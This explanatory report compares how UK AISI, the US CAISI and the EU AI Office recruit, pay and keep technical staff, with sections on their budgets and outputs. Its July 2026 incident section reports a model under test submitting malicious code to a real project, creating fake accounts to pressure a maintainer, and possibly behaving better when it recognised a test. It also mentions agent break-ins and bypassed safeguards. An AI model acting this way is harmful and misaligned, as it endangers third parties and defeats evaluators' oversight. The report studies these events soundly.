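Most civil servants' pay depends on their grade, and a salary that suits an experienced official may be far too low to attract a machine-learning engineer. UK AISI therefore pays technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary. For one grade, it has advertised total pay of £65,000 to £75,000 on a base of £35,720, so the allowance made up roughly half of the total.

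Senior technical staff at the AI Security Institute generally earned £105,000 to £145,000 in August 2025, according to its job advert *Research Director* (2025), which left room for higher offers. The research director post was outside the pay framework for the government's digital specialists. Pay may have changed since then. In November 2026, the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still described an allowance but gave no amounts.

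The allowance raises take-home pay but not pensions. The institute pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into each employee's pension, or about £10,300 a year on a base of £35,720. If the whole £65,000 to £75,000 were base salary, the contribution would be £18,800 to £21,700. A candidate with a company offer may therefore find the pension less of an advantage than they would expect from the percentage. The allowance lets the government avoid raising the salary scale for everyone else in the grade.

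Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that, even with the allowance, the institute pays less than the private sector. It attracts staff in other ways, such as early access to models, plenty of computing power and freedom from product deadlines. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, left Google DeepMind expecting to give up technical safety research for policy advice, because the companies had better access to frontier models. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls that view "a bad take", arguing that companies' safety teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, which leaves plenty of useful research for people outside.

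### Hiring without an open competition

The Civil Service Commission enforces the rule that civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. In 2024 UK AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted expected a much faster process. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that candidates in their field normally go from application to starting work within a week. That sounds optimistic even for a company, but a slow competition would clearly lose some candidates.

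British law lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the government could not find the necessary skills among its existing staff. The commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without open competition if the type of role and the selection process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

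The commission monitored how the institute used these approvals, then expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more exceptions. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. Such an approval lets the institute interview a researcher who has just resigned from a frontier developer and make an offer without first advertising the job and waiting for other applicants.

The commission doesn't state how many people the institute hired this way or how long each appointment took. In the standard process, applicants for technical roles still complete one or two skills assessments after the written application, then two to four interviews, including one with the leadership.

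Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the British public sector's name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can also make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills. A panel reading an anonymous form, for example, may not realise that the applicant invented a well-known method of getting round a model's safeguards. But hiding names makes it harder for managers to favour their friends, which matters in a small field like AI safety, where many people know each other.

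UK AISI has loosened some of these practices. It adapts the selection process to each technical role, and it doesn't make candidates for other jobs answer in the "STAR" format (situation, task, action, result) that civil service interviewers often expect.

Rigid promotion is harder for the institute to fix alone. Civil servants usually move up by winning a vacancy at a higher grade, so a researcher whose skills have grown quickly may have to wait for someone else to leave. Wallich, a former employee, says this causes frustration, though that is one person's view of the system in general. Irving is more positive, and thinks friction with the rest of government has eased in many ways because good results persuaded officials to give the institute more freedom.

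### Foreign staff and secret work

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, such as those on its cyber team, and it sponsors their visas. Its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens, people with indefinite leave to remain in Britain and a few other groups.

A visa doesn't give that engineer access to secret material. Some roles need no vetting, but the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more, according to the institute's careers page. The rule seems to vary, since the chemical and biological team says in its recruitment notice that it accepts five of the last ten years.

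If the engineer arrived in January 2027, they could immediately start studying whether models deceive their users. They would usually become eligible for the lower levels of vetting in January 2029, and for Developed Vetting in 2032 at the earliest. Technical recruits may not stay that long. The advert for research directors asked for only a 12-month commitment, and someone who stayed two years would leave just as they became eligible for the lower levels.

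Foreign experts can still contribute a great deal to unclassified research. But Wallich points out that the restrictions can stop them from sharing what they know in classified meetings. This matters most for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where risk modelling relies heavily on secret information.

### Who has left

UK AISI does not appear to publish figures on turnover, length of stay or where staff go when they leave. Many departures are on public record, mostly of senior people.

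Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped found the institute, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By October 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete.

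Irving started work in April 2024 and left about two years later to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. By October 2026 Irving was chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Leung stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would stay at the institute as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution in California. Wallich now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit.

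Three of these people went to American institutions, none of them a frontier developer. This is weak evidence about the institute's other staff, because a mid-level engineer's move to OpenAI would attract much less attention. Irving and Leung kept advisory roles, so the institute still has some of their knowledge.

Some turnover is intended, since the commission describes exceptions to open competition as a way to bring in specialists for a fixed period. A team of 100 technical employees would need 50 recruits a year to maintain its size if they stayed for an average of two years, or 25 if they stayed for four. Publishing the actual average stay would show how close the institute is to its limit.

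Senior researchers are probably the hardest to replace. In the farewell post, Irving encouraged experienced research directors to apply for the vacant job. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings. At least four were general invitations to express interest, including one for research directors.

### What the staff have achieved

By mid-2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT. In a written answer to Parliament that March, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said this testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at "dozens", citing DSIT's annual report.

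These totals come from the government, which has an interest in showing that its institute works, and they don't measure how serious the flaws were. Better evidence would be a count of the flaws that developers credit the institute with finding, taken from their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch. The peer said some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before the launch. Anthropic may have fixed the worst problems before the launch, but the institute had no power to make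 it do so.

The institute's research has also given the government measurements that it would otherwise have to get from the companies. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling about every eight months, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that by May 2026 the institute had found a doubling time of five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend.

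In another study, the AI Security Institute compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On cyber tasks, two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When ministers learn that a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, they can therefore estimate roughly how long it will be before criminals can download a model that does the same. The institute has also published academic work, including a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

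People at several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Wallich and a colleague developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants.

The clearest sign of the institute's influence came after its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. The institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). That day, Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee and set out four principles for AI, including human control and independent verification. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*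 (Byrne, 2026), he said the change also came from talks with developers and other leaders, so the institute was not its only cause.

Irving describes having similar influence in private. Within days of arriving, he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the institute's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went wrong. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

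In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes how its researchers replayed the scenario with changes. In one version they told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised a test.

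Few public bodies could have done this work, which required people who could reconstruct what an agent had done, design a controlled comparison and interpret an ambiguous result. The institute also reported the incident itself, which suggests it is willing to publish embarrassing findings. But its team had more than two years of testing experience and failed to contain a model, and a newer team copying its methods would run the same risk.

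### Testing by permission

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

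The White House dropped the request 17 days later, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which attributes the news to the Telegraph. The White House and both companies did not immediately comment. The institute had the same specialists and computing power throughout those 17 days, but a foreign government could stop its staff from seeing the models they most needed to test.

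MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator, so it can't force a company to act when the two disagree about a model's safety. They list ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a deployment.

A law on access would help if a developer simply stopped cooperating. It would do less in a dispute like September's, because most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. An American company facing a British legal order and a contrary request from the White House might delay its British launch and share nothing. Such a law could also make companies less willing to share information it didn't cover. Still, a legal right to access would give Britain, which now relies on goodwill, something to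 bargain with.

### What other governments could copy

Most of the staffing rules should be fairly easy to copy. A finance ministry can approve a pay allowance for a small group of specialists, and a civil service regulator can approve faster hiring in return for regular reports. The Civil Service Commission has already extended class approvals to other organisations, so the method isn't specific to AI. Countries that restrict government jobs to citizens may have to change their laws to hire foreign engineers, or else employ them through a university or a separate public company. Inspect is free, so a new institute would have less engineering to do.

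London's existing pool of researchers clearly helped Britain recruit senior staff, since Irving came from Google DeepMind and several early leaders came from Oxford and Cambridge. The pool's overall contribution is harder to judge, but dedicated safety organisations can't have supplied most of the staff. In McAleese's count, the larger ones in London, excluding UK AISI, had only 69 technical FTEs in 2025, fewer than the institute now employs. Many of the institute's recruits must have come from abroad or from other kinds of machine learning, software and security work.

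The wider pool of AI researchers is probably more important. A team of 100 equals about 0.3 per cent of the AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in Britain, but 1.5 per cent of those in Singapore. A small country building a team that size would have to recruit a much larger share of the researchers in its universities and companies, or bring in more people from abroad.

Other governments would find Britain's timing and political support even harder to reproduce. Britain began recruiting in mid-2023 with the backing of then prime minister Rishi Sunak. Its head start was short, because the United States had its own institute by April 2024, when the two agreed to test models together and allow staff transfers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help, so a government that starts now faces more competition for the same people.

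A new institute would also have to win developers' trust without Britain's record, and American officials might object to its getting early access. The institute could still begin with far fewer than 100 people. UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, when it published its first technical results on leading models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities.

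## Why has the US government's testing centre stayed small?

CAISI has stayed small mainly because Congress gives it about $10 million a year, enough for 20 to 30 people. Federal pay limits and a citizenship rule reduce the number of candidates, but the centre couldn't afford many more specialists even if they applied. It also lost two directors in quick succession in 2026, and the White House has made major decisions on frontier models with little input from the people who test them.

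### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month that Britain's taskforce became an institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre got its present name after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

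The centre's testing changed less than its name. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under President Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. According to a NIST presentation (2026), its agreements with developers also waive their terms of service so that staff can try to break the models.

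NIST lost staff in the federal cuts of 2025. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the "gutting of agencies" among its reasons to doubt that the administration can oversee AI risks. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* called the centre's funding "precarious" and cited reports that NIST's offices were "crumbling".

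### Two directors gone

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Burns was out after four days, according to Transformer. A department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns had to resign after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The government was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

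The Post's explanation is more convincing. The department must have known about Burns's previous jobs when it made the appointment, so the objection probably came from outside it. The reported objection was specifically to Anthropic, although it is fair to ask whether anyone from a frontier developer should run such a centre, given the potential conflicts of interest. Anthropic has the largest technical safety team of any company in McAleese's count, and its researchers now have a reason not to apply.

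Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The post was still vacant in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

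The centre has no permanent director, so it is nobody's main job to argue for its budget or persuade senior researchers to join. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST.

### $10 million or $15 million?

Published figures for the centre's budget differ but are compatible. The Associated Press story gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies around $80 million for Britain. Transformer gives about $15 million for the centre and almost six times as much for Britain, or a little under $90 million.

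The American figures differ because of a loan. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government technology projects. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, adding $5 million a year. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so $10 million is the better figure for late 2026 unless the centre had money left over or found a new source.

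The Federation of American Scientists had earlier put the centre's budget at a tenth of Britain's, but the £100 million it lists for UK AISI was the institute's initial funding rather than a yearly budget. The gap is far wider than any of these ratios when measured as a share of all government spending. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain on that measure.

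The think tank also estimates the cost of a specialist. It assumes a salary of $195,200 and, based on NIST's usual ratio of running costs to salaries, a full cost of about $350,000. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and almost nothing else. It then adds 10 per cent for other overheads and, on that new total, another 10 per cent for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. This raises the cost per employee to about $454,000, so $10 million covers 22 people. Two or three of them would be support staff, leaving 19 or 20 specialists.

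On the same assumptions, $15 million covers 33 people. Other evidence suggests a similar number. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times the American centre's staff, and it has just over 100 technical employees. If the ratio holds for technical staff, the American centre has about 30. The cost-based estimate is rough because it uses one salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

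The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre 17 tasks, from biological evaluations to tracking foreign competitors, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The centre has 22 staff, little more than one person per task.

A $10 million budget would also leave little for computing, about $680,000 a year at 8 per cent. One inquiry like METR's into the Hugging Face break-in, which took roughly $400,000 in computing credits, would use more than half of that. A developer could supply the credits instead, but that would make the centre somewhat less independent.

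### Pay, citizenship and borrowed staff

In December 2025 the centre advertised for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco, at $120,579 to $195,200 a year (NIST, *Apply on USAJobs*). At the time, $195,200 was the maximum salary for Washington staff on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale.

British pay is no better. Senior technical staff at UK AISI earned £105,000 to £145,000 in 2025, or about $131,000 to $181,000 at the exchange rate in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. Low pay therefore can't explain why UK AISI has three times as many people as the US centre. The US centre may still lose its best candidates because of pay, since its San Francisco office competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

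NIST can legally pay more by creating special senior posts for scientists and technical experts, or by hiring through the "excepted service", which is exempt from some of the usual federal hiring rules. The Institute for Progress thinks the centre will need these routes for senior researchers and team leaders. But the money still has to come from the same small budget, and paying five people an extra $70,000 each would cost as much as hiring one more specialist.

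Citizenship is a stricter limit. The advertised job was open only to US citizens, whereas UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles. Interface found that foreign workers make up 67 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions, which suggests that the US rule excludes many candidates, though some of them may have since become citizens.

Security clearance requirements further limit who can do some of the centre's work. The centre leads unclassified evaluations, but its 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings. American clearances are generally open only to citizens, and background checks can take months, so new staff may have to wait before they can join those tests.

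The centre works around some of these limits by borrowing experts from other agencies. It chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, whose members include the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies already employ biologists, weapons scientists and cyber specialists, many of them with security clearances. An Energy Department physicist could write questions on nuclear weapons and mark a model's answers, while the centre's engineers worked on getting the most complete answers out of the model.

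The centre can also bring in guest researchers and work with non-profits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some other outside bodies, and other agencies can lend the centre employees without charging for them. Research agreements with METR, RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities give the centre access to private benchmarks that it would otherwise have to build.

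These arrangements save money, but the Institute for Progress calls temporary staffing "piecemeal" and thinks it would not be enough even for a minimal version of the centre. A professor on loan for a year may leave just after learning how to test the newest models. Borrowed staff may also have divided loyalties if their permanent employer does business with a developer.

In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Other parts of the government also have trouble recruiting. Auditors found that a Pentagon office for AI oversight had filled only three of its ten posts.

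The centre has still attracted some very good people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Transformer reports that many regard the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

### The halt on publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order Trump signed on 2 June.

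That order created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. It also set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of it. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

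Some secrecy is defensible, because a report explaining exactly how a model broke into a hospital's network could help criminals do the same. But the government could withhold those details and still publish the conclusion. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid insecure Chinese models.

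The Associated Press exaggerated when it reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, after the reported order. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the centre published another, on GLM-5.3, on 17 September. Each report came out about a month after the model's release. The centre's news page also lists joint work with UK AISI during the summer.

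The halt therefore seems to apply to reviews of American developers' models. American models still appear in the assessments of Chinese models for comparison, but the public no longer gets separate reports on them. A hospital choosing an AI agent can read how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page the agent reads. The hospital would have to rely on the developer, UK AISI or an outside evaluator for similar tests of a new American model.

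The centre has also continued to write guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets past its operator's limits. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count, although it fell outside the definition in California's SB 53. The practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary.

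In November the centre published draft advice on uplift studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. So a small team can still influence how others test models, even when it can't publish all its own results.

### The export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government allowed only American citizens to use the models, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Commerce Department also houses the government's main team of AI testers.

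The testers had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle between people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre also had little role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

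Elected leaders and their advisers should make decisions like these, because they involve trade and foreign policy as well as technical risk. But they need technical evidence to choose a measure that fits the problem. If a weakness in the safeguards lets any user extract instructions for a cyberattack, limiting the model to US citizens would still let American criminals extract them. If the main worry is foreign spies, the same limit makes more sense. An evaluation can help show which risk is more serious.

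Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and advice given in private may have mattered more than outsiders know. Its comparison with Britain may also understate the centre's work. Safety documents for GPT-5.6 and the two Anthropic models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. But the centre shares its results with developers confidentially, so it may have found flaws that nobody made public, and outsiders have little way to check while the halt lasts.

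Neither the US centre nor UK AISI can compel a developer to act on its findings. UK AISI has done better at getting other parts of government to use its work, with close links to the National Cyber Security Centre and the prime minister's office.

### Proposals for more money and a legal basis

Politicians in both parties want a larger centre. The table shows the main proposals and how many employees each could fund at a full cost of about $454,000 per person.

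| Budget | Amount per year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| 2026 appropriation plus half the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 44 |
| Institute for Progress, minimal version | $26 million | 57 |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | 185 |
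| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | $100 million | 220 |

The minimal version could run basic tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks on new American and foreign models, but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The full version could carry out everything in the AI Action Plan.

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an even larger body, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million, plus at least $155 million to set it up. The yearly budget works out at $800,000 to $1 million per specialist, about twice the Institute for Progress's figure. Secure computing probably accounts for much of the difference. Some tests require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The memo therefore recommends a cluster that could withstand attacks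 by foreign governments. The cluster could be fairly small, because testing needs far fewer chips than training. Estimates cited in the memo range from 128 to 512 chips.

Congress has struggled to provide even the smaller sums. In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Members wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors legislation on the centre, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A discussion draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise that amount. But it would also override some state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed, and its chances in this Congress are poor.

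The centre's budget depends on the administration's priorities as well as on Congress. NIST has a core research account of about $1.1 billion, and its leaders can move roughly 70 per cent of that between projects. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take just under a tenth of this flexible money. NIST's other laboratories would lose funding, so the change would be unpopular inside the agency.

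The AI Security and Innovation Act would also write the centre into law. Its duties now rest on decisions by the commerce secretary and the White House, which a later administration could reverse. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, and might reassure researchers thinking of leaving secure jobs to join it. To prevent a repeat of 2026, Congress would also have to protect the director from dismissal without good cause, or require the centre to publish its findings except where they would endanger security.

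Some lawmakers want to move the centre as well. The Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private auditors of AI developers. Others have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of handling nuclear secrets. Moving to a security department would probably give the centre better access to classified work, but could make it harder to publish or to work with researchers who lack clearances.

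### Moving closer to the White House

The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the centre without any change in the law. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that around April 2026 Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

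Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is some evidence for both views. Kratsios, one of the centre's two new managers, told Congress in January 2026 that it would benefit from more resources. Cairncross, the other, helped to stop the centre's public reports five months later.

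Access to political leaders helps a testing body, and the Federation of American Scientists wanted the centre's director to become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. UK AISI benefited from similar access when its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister. But UK AISI also publishes its research, and it published its directors' warning to the prime minister. If the American centre can report its findings on American models only to the White House, Congress and the public will learn about a dangerous flaw only if the White House or the developer chooses to tell them.

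The move could also weaken the team in the short term, since three people are about a tenth of a staff of 30.

The extra attention has not yet brought more money, and the Associated Press still put the budget at $10 million in November. The next chance to increase it is the president's budget request for fiscal year 2028, which the Institute for Progress considers the administration's strongest way to influence what Congress provides.

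## Can the European Union and smaller countries staff AI oversight?

Unlike the British and American testing bodies, the EU AI Office has a legal right to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. But its safety unit has only about 40 people, and the office normally hires only EU citizens. Smaller countries have fewer specialists and usually host no frontier developer. The EU and several of these countries have pooled some of their expertise. This helps them design tests, but it did little for Australia when an AI agent broke into one of its government websites.

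### Two years to reach 140 staff

In May 2024 the European Commission announced that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). A year later the office had 100 (Euronews, 2025). By about September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to more than 160.

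The AI Office seems to have missed that target. In 2026, a few months before the office gained its full powers, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that it had "more than 140" staff. She said over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. Most of those 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The other 100 or so include lawyers, economists and administrators, and several of the office's units promote European AI rather than regulate it.

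Two other figures appeared in the press that summer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake. If 38 newcomers had joined a safety unit of 40 in August, it would have had nearly 80 people by late September, when the New York Times still counted about 40. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which reports that count, is published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation. The 38 may be people working in other units or posts that the Commission has yet to fill.

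A safety unit of 40 people is larger than the whole American testing centre, which has an estimated 20 to 30, but less than half the size of UK AISI's technical team. It also has more to do than either, because it enforces a law as well as testing models. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so the unit has about 1.5 people per signatory. Many of those companies need little attention, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each occupy a whole team.

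Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff between them. Eight think tanks have since asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a Commission plan to hire 53 more people, partly to bring more enforcement of the AI Act to Brussels. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, lists about 40 openings expected during 2027. But these are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, and they cover both the safety and compliance units. The Commission may also cancel them if the budget falls short. The safety unit is therefore unlikely to double in size in 2027.

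### Contracts, pay and passports

The 2027 jobs come with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. Applicants register in a database run by EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and fill in a separate form to express interest. When a post opens, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test and an interview, but passing the test doesn't guarantee a job.

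This system suits applicants who can wait better than those with other offers. A safety researcher who resigned from a frontier developer in mid-September 2026 would have missed the 8 September deadline for expressing interest, and the posts weren't due to open until 2027. UK AISI could have interviewed the same person straight away, using its exemption from open competition. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (about September 2025) reports that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

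The office's advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from $55,000 to $120,000. EU Jobs, a site that collects vacancies, lists pay at other EU bodies of €4,449 to €5,034 a month, or about €53,000 to €60,000 a year, for contract staff in the grade that covers most of the new posts. UK AISI has offered £65,000 to £75,000 for one of its technical grades, roughly €74,000 to €86,000 at the exchange rates Transformer used. But EU employees pay very little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller and could be close to zero. Both bodies pay far less than the top AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn seven figures.

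The office probably loses more candidates because of its citizenship requirement than because of its pay. The recruitment notice requires EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a working knowledge of a second. An Indian engineer who has lived in Paris for ten years can't apply, and neither can a British researcher without EU citizenship. Siddhi Pal of Interface told Transformer that many Europeans with the right skills have already left for the United States or settled in London, and others prefer Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

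EU rules allow institutions to employ people from outside the bloc under certain conditions, but doing so for a powerful post can provoke political opposition. When the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton for a senior job in competition policy, she withdrew after critics, including French president Emmanuel Macron, objected to the choice of a non-EU candidate. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described an unwritten wish to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, which makes filling a niche post even slower.

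Around September 2025, the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. At least two people had left the office for UK AISI that year. If both came from the safety unit, that is a noticeable loss for a team of about 40.

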